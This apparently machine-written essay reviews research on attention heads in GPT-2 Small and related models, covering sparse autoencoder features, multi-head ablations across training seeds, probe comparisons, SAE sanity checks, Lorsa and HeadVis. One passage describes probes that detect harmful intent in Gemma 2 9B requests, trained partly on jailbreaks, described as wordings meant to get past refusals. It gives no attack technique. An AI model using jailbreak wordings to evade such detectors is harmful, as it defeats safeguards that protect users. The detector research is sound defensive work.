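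Two side findings from this work affect how one reads a list of features. In the vectors that determine what head 10.0 attends to, the SAEs learned features for nearly all of the 216 names as the non-repeated name, but for at most 22 as the repeated name, although the model uses both. The features for non-repeated names were only slightly larger, and shrinking them led the SAEs to learn more features for repeated names. A role can therefore be missing from a head's features because another role produces somewhat stronger activations. The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more features with no clear meaning. If that happened in the survey's SAEs, a head with one simple role could have a top-ten list with no apparent pattern. Both findings come from SAEs trained on IOI sentences, so it is unknown how often these effects occur in ordinary SAEs.

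### Sets of heads, and the same model trained again

Zeroing one head at a time worked for head 10.2, but it can miss a job that several heads share. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured this on the IOI task, using pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated and so have different right answers. They ran the model on one sentence but, at the last token only, replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those heads' outputs on the other sentence. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the other sentence's answer.

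They tested each of the 144 heads individually, every pair of heads, and all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences. They then repeated the procedure on five models with the same architecture as GPT-2 Small. These five differed from one another only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random elements of training.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
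|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

In GPT-2 Small, no single head changed the answer more than 7.2% of the time, but heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together changed it 90.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues classify all three as S-inhibition heads. Someone who tested them separately might conclude that none of them mattered much. Readers could not infer their joint effect from the survey, which describes 7.9 only as a head for reasoning and justification and leaves 8.6 and 8.10 off its list of notable heads. A positive result from removing one head, as for 10.2, is still informative, but a negative result is much weaker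 evidence because other heads may be doing the same job.

The exact number of heads depends on the 90% threshold, which GPT-2 Small barely reaches. At a 95% threshold, it would need four heads. The gap between one head and three is too large for the choice of threshold to explain.

Results from the other five models suggest that the survey's catalogue of heads may not apply to another model. All six models get at least 98.9% of the sentences right, but each of the five needs only two heads, and no two of them use the same pair. Some of this variation may be only in numbering, because the heads within a layer have no natural order and head 8.4 in one model could do the same job as head 8.7 in another. But the layers also differ. GPT-2 Small's three heads are in layers 7 and 8, while each of the other models has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. In one of those models, the pair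 includes head 10.7, which is the position of the copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small. OpenAI trained GPT-2 Small with a different recipe from the other five, so the seed may not explain all of its difference from them.

These results concern one task and one token position, and He and colleagues did not ask whether the same kinds of head appear in other models. The signs of long-prefix induction in GPT-2 Medium suggest that some kinds do. A researcher could therefore use the survey as a list of behaviours to look for in another model, but would have to find which heads produce them there.

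## How later work on sparse autoencoders and attention bears on the survey

In March 2025, a year after the survey, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a research update that gave a much less favourable assessment of SAEs. Conmy and Nanda, who co-wrote the survey, were among the update's eight authors. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against, so the team asked whether SAEs could compete with simpler tools on a practical task.

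### Detecting a known concept

The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of all the entries in an activation vector, while their SAE probes used only one feature or a handful. The training requests included some jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. The final test used different datasets and new jailbreaks. The team expected the SAE probes to perform well on it, because a probe with only a few meaningful features is less able to learn accidental patterns.

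The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new data. Probes with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and worked on further requests of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

It is debatable how much this shows about SAEs. The researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better probes, because the experiment really tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on few concepts. Nanda replied that such a gap still suggests a failure to find the right concept. Another of the team's results supports him, since linear probes also did somewhat worse on the new data when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. That comparison doesn't restrict the number of features, so the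 SAEs must have lost some relevant information.

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing their own results and other groups' failures. They still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour and finding flaws in data. For example, they had learned from an SAE feature for question marks that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probes.

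In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), with Nanda as senior author, ran a broader test comparing SAE probes with baselines on 113 datasets, including conditions with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or altered test data. SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets, and adding them to a researcher's set of methods did not improve results on average. Simple probes could also find most of the dataset flaws that SAE features had revealed. The researchers describe their work as one data point and not a wholesale critique of SAEs.

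The survey never used features as detectors, and neither study tested attention-output SAEs or GPT-2 Small. The lost information still matters, because a head may have a role for which the SAE has no good feature. Kantamneni and colleagues also describe a feature that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms. It identified them almost perfectly in English but did not respond to the French phrase at all, so someone who read only English examples would describe it too broadly. The survey's descriptions could contain similar mistakes, although this would affect their exact wording more than the number of roles per head.

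### The case for SAEs as tools for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are valuable for discovering unknown concepts, and that the negative results concern tasks where a researcher must name the concept in advance, such as detecting harmful intent or steering a model towards a topic. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so a probe trained directly on those activations unsurprisingly does better. But because a probe is trained for a chosen concept, it can't replace an SAE for listing concepts that nobody thought to look for.

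Their examples include finding which concepts in a headline predict how many readers engage with it, and which concepts a language model represents while adding numbers or writing a poem. In each case, the concept is the result of the analysis. The survey belongs in the same category because Krzyzanowski did not start with a list of possible roles. His reading led the team to the two roles of head 10.2 and the division between the layer 5 induction heads, and they then tested both findings without the SAE.

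Nanda largely agrees with this account of where SAEs are useful. In his reply to Marks, he said that most of SAEs' impressive applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses, though he was unsure whether that justified making them the field's central focus. One of his co-authors compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which find useful groups in data without guaranteeing that the groups are the true ones. He added that it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that take fewer resources.

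Because of this distinction, most of the probing results do not count against the survey. The distinction does not show that a hypothesis is right, though, and most of the survey's descriptions were never tested in a separate experiment.

### SAEs with random parts

If a feature can look meaningful without reflecting anything the model uses, reading features is weak evidence even for discovery. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four modern types of SAE on these activations.

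When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, mostly the most common ones in each case. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. These results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features, and they suggest that a head's rarer roles are the most likely to be missed. The survey used an older SAE design that was not among the four, so the percentages don't transfer to it.

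For real models, where the true features are unknown, the researchers trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. An SAE's decoder contains the directions it adds together, and its encoder determines when each feature is active. The table gives results for one modern type of SAE on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Higher scores are better. "Detection" measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, and "editing" measures how well the features can be used to change one fact without changing others.

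| SAE | Restriction | Variation explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions stay near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder weights fixed at random, thresholds learned | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. This is somewhat too strong, because their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. In their wider set of comparisons, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 detection comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. But the advantage was often small considering how much of each baseline was random.

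The interpretability scores matter most for the survey. A language model described each feature from its strongest examples and used the description to predict which other passages would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. But a soft-frozen SAE can still learn when each feature should be active, so its features may respond to something real even though their directions are nearly random. The frozen encoder tests more directly whether random features look meaningful. For about 30% of its features, the predictions were right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

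The survey's figure of 80% of randomly chosen features being judged interpretable had no such baseline, so it doesn't show how much the SAEs learned. It also weights rare and common features equally. Smith and colleagues warn that an SAE could score well on such an average by having thousands of simple, rare features, even if a few uninterpretable ones did most of the reconstruction. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each feature is active.

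Misleading features could inflate the survey's count of polysemantic heads too. If a head's ten features each looked meaningful but had little to do with the head, they would probably seem unrelated to each other, and Krzyzanowski would have counted the head as polysemantic. The earlier estimate that unreadable features explain only some of his verdicts does not cover features that are readable but misleading.

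The attribution score provides some protection, because it depends on the decoder's directions. A random direction has slices of nearly equal length, so it scores low on every head. A soft-frozen direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its slice lengths must then add up to at least

0.8 × √12 ≈ 2.77

The whole direction has length 1, so under this condition one slice can be at most about 0.81 long, and the highest possible score is about 0.81 / 2.77, or 0.29. Feature 29342, which scores 0.49 on head 7.9, and the 158 features that score at least 0.5 on head 6.9 must have moved much further from any random starting point. The "people's names" feature in layer 2 has a top score of 0.23, which a nearly random direction could also have.

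A high score shows that training concentrated a feature in one head, but it doesn't prove that the feature's description is correct. The agreement with known heads is further evidence that the results aren't due to chance, since random features would be unlikely to give head 6.9 ten induction features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

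### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

Other researchers have tried to improve on the survey's method by decomposing a whole attention layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduces Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which replaces the layer with thousands of small heads trained to predict its output from its input. These heads learn their own attention patterns instead of using the model's.

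Each small head computes

output = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ) × w

Here aⱼ is the small head's attention to token j, vⱼ is a single number it reads from that token, and w is a fixed direction, so the head can vary only how strongly it writes along w. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers of 12 heads like GPT-2 Small, Lorsa uses about 6,000 small heads per layer and keeps the 64 most active at each token. Each group of 64 heads shares the weights that determine their attention patterns. Performance fell when the researchers simplified those weights, so it remains difficult to explain why a small head attends where it does.

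Lorsa's small heads were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. The researchers made 24 comparisons, two for each layer, using a language model to write and test the descriptions. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. It also recovered familiar behaviours such as induction, succession and copy suppression. Since Lorsa and SAEs are separate methods, this makes it less likely that such behaviours are artefacts of SAEs. Both methods left most of their units inactive, so the large number of dead features in the survey's layer 11 may reflect a wider difficulty with attention layers.

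The Lorsa paper misreports the survey. It says the survey recorded failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2, and uses this as evidence that most heads have no intelligible pattern. Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, which they define as having "multiple unrelated roles". Krzyzanowski could describe many of these heads, and finding several roles in a head differs from failing to find any. The survey does support the Lorsa paper's separate point that a head can serve several purposes.

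### One head with three behaviours, and another that may have only one

Work on a more recent model supports the survey's general picture but challenges one of its inferences. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying attention heads across ordinary text and applies it to Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5.

One early head was already known to help track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. The new study found that it also connects the pieces of long words, as when "ability" attends to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the pieces of years, as when "776" attends to "1" in "1776". These three behaviours account for most of the examples the researchers saw and form separate clusters in plots of the head's internal activations. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, although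 they have not tested this more directly by splitting it into three working heads. The result is good evidence that the survey's central finding is not limited to GPT-2 Small or to SAEs, but one head can't show how common polysemanticity is.

Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, it also acts when the model classifies a passage's sentiment or follows a dialogue between two speakers. Different features are active in each case, and the features for multiple-choice questions never occur together with those for sentiment. A reader who saw a list of these features might well conclude that the head has several unrelated roles.

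Luger and colleagues found signs that the head does the same thing in each case, which is to attend to content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it. They took the feature for "correct answer", applied the weights that determine where the head attends, and looked for other features that ended up nearby. These included several other kinds of relevant content whose original directions were almost unrelated, so the head seems to treat them as the same thing. When they did this for the years behaviour of the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years.

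Their best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, but they are not fully convinced, since they examined only a handful of examples and lack a precise description to test. Even so, the case shows a weakness in the survey's reasoning, because unrelated features can result from one general operation on different kinds of content. This may also be true of head 5.10 in GPT-2 Small, the possible "general context" head. Applying the same weight comparison to the survey's 130 polysemantic heads would help separate heads like these from those that perform several unrelated operations.

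A third head shows how direct feature attribution can mislead a reader. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had placed information about Zambia at that "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The survey's pages list the earlier tokens that contributed to a feature, but readers can't always tell from a token what information the head used at that position.

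### Why one behaviour becomes many features

The answer-selection head is hard to describe partly because it can copy many kinds of content. Induction heads present the same problem in a simpler form. An induction head that attends to "Times" should make "Times" more likely, and one that attends to "board" should make "board" more likely. Its value and output matrices together do roughly this:

W ≈ s₁c₁ᵀ + s₂c₂ᵀ + s₃c₃ᵀ + …

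In each term, c is the direction that represents a particular token, and s is the direction that makes that token more likely to come next. Each term is a rank-one matrix, so it can write along only one direction. The whole head in GPT-2 Small can have rank up to 64. An SAE feature or small Lorsa head also writes along a single direction, so it can capture only one piece of the copying operation. Lorsa accordingly yielded separate induction heads for "ve", last names and abbreviations.

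When one behaviour is split across many features, those features can fill a head's top-ten list and hide its other roles. Head 6.9, which has at least 158 features with high scores, could be such a case. If the features have no obvious common theme, a reader may instead count one behaviour as several. Splitting can therefore make the survey's estimate too low or too high.

### Whether one behaviour can be spread over several heads

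The survey's approach also assumes that it makes sense to describe heads one at a time. Under the hypothesis of attention superposition, a behaviour may be spread over several heads that each have other behaviours too. The Lorsa paper says in its main text that about 25% of its units are spread over multiple heads, but the counts in its appendix put the share at about half. Accounting for 90% of a unit took one original head for about half of the units, two for a quarter, and three or more for the rest. The 25% in the main text therefore fits only the units that needed at least three.

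Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also found extensive sharing among attention heads. They divided the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces, only a few of which should matter for any given input. The model had to keep working when they removed the other pieces, even in combinations chosen to do the most damage. In attention layers, the resulting pieces typically spanned several heads and had interpretable roles.

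Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition exists, but say they have no confirmed example in a real large language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. It isn't enough for heads to share a behaviour. For example, one Lorsa unit that predicts "you" by induction draws almost equally on two heads of Pythia-160M, but both are recognisable induction heads. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in GPT-2 Small, which jointly changed the model's answer in the IOI task, would not qualify either, because researchers had already identified each one's role. A method that favours using few pieces may also combine two heads that do the same thing, even if each is easy to understand separately.

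The evidence that heads share behaviours is therefore much stronger than the evidence for behaviours that can't be seen in any single head. Either kind would add to the joint behaviour that the survey's ranking misses. If Lorsa's proportions held for GPT-2 Small, about half of its attention behaviours would involve more than one head.

The claim that most heads are polysemantic does not depend on how this dispute ends. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have several roles without any superposition. Unlike a neuron, which writes along a single direction and so needs other neurons to separate its meanings, a head can write each behaviour along a different direction, and later layers can distinguish the behaviours using that head's output alone.
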